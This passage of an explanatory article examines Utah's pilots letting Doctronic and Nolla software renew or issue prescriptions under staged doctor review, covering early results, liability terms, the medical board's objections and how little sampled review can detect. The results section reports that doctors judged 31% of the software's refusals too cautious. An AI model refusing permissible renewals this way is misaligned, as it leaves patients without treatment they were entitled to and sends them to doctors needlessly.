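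| After that | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser middle stage for Doctronic, in which doctors would check only 10% of cases. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts Nolla's middle stage at about 500 patients after the first 100.

### The first results

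After seven months, Doctronic was still in its first stage. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors considered 31% of the software's refusals too cautious.

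For every 100 requests, this means the software would recommend about 72 renewals. The first doctor would question six or seven of these, and both doctors would question about two. The software would also send about nine people to a doctor unnecessarily. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, states that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with one another, and that disagreements mostly involved mild risks.

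Those figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent review. A more basic problem is that the doctors judged each case from the information the software had gathered. If its questions missed something, or the patient left it out, the reviewer could approve a bad renewal without knowing.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that the pharmacy record shows what a patient collected, but not recent blood tests, new diagnoses or the reason a hospital stopped a drug. A patient whose kidneys have begun to fail might need a lower dose and not know it. The office considered requiring access to the full medical record, but decided this would exclude many of the people the scheme should help, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients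 to share their records or have a free video visit, and ask why if they refuse. The office argues that many pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew prescriptions with no more information, but concedes that a pharmacist often knows the patient and can talk to them in person.

It also asked for stricter rules on riskier drugs. The software should no longer renew flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Before renewing blood thinners such as apixaban, it should ask about bleeding and planned operations, and a doctor should see the patient after about 90 days. The presentation to the medical board lists one drug as removed.

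### Who answers for a bad renewal

Under its scheme, Utah agreed not to discipline Doctronic for practising without a licence, or doctors who appear as the prescriber on a prescription renewal only because they relied on the software. The agreement leaves patients free to sue for compensation.

Doctronic's terms of service undercut that promise by stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the May memorandum, the office asked Doctronic to remove both terms, arguing that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement. By the time Nolla signed in 2026, the state had made the absence of such terms a condition. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's terms may not limit its liability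 for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and the state reviews them before launch.

This resembles Digital Diagnostics' promise, except that the state requires it. The patient still has the burden of proof, and the agreement does not specify which standard a court should apply to software that acts as a prescriber.

State and federal law technically bar AI from handling prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Patients therefore depend mainly on Utah's checks.

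### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic scheme only after it was live. In April 2026 the board called for the scheme's immediate suspension, arguing that every refill needs a clinical reassessment and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

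That answer was fair for the first stage but did not address the later ones. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made this objection in May, warning that the design would make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and board members helped plan the acne scheme.

### How much the stages can detect

Staged oversight works only if the early stages include enough patients to reveal dangerous errors. If doctors reviewed 250 patients and found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, the upper limit would be about 0.24%, or roughly one patient in 400. That limit would be reassuring if the system were prescribing allergy tablets, but not if it were prescribing blood thinners.

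The last stage is weaker. Suppose the software issues 10,000 renewals a month and 10 of them are dangerous. Doctors who check 5 to 10% at random would see, on average, at most one of the dangerous renewals a month, and in many months none. Complaints, pharmacists' queries and hospital admissions would have to reveal the rest. It would be better to check a larger share of renewals for the riskiest drugs and a smaller share of the others.

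Nolla's scheme is a closer test of autonomous diagnosis because the software assesses a condition that the patient has no earlier prescription for. Patients upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health. The app then produces a severity score (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*) and can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. Severe cases go to a doctor, and patients check in every week. The app costs $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

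Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Judging accuracy would also require the results and the reference standard. With 100 patients in the first stage, a serious error affecting up to 3% of patients could go unseen. Accepting that uncertainty is sensible for mild acne, because a wrong cream rarely does lasting harm. For the same reason, a good result with acne would be little evidence that software should handle chest pain, or even a changing mole, for which NHS hospitals use DERM.

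Neither scheme has a comparison group. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit, since the company will measure most outcomes only in later stages. Patients choose to take part, so participants may be healthier or more organised than non-participants.

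In October the state also approved pilots for prescription refills and for pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three new pilots could end with no human reviewing each case. The presentation to the medical board mentions about 40 more proposals and several ways to regulate such systems permanently. One is a licence like a doctor's, with testing by the FDA and a supervised "digital residency". Another is a formal clinical trial, which could include the comparison group that the pilots lack.
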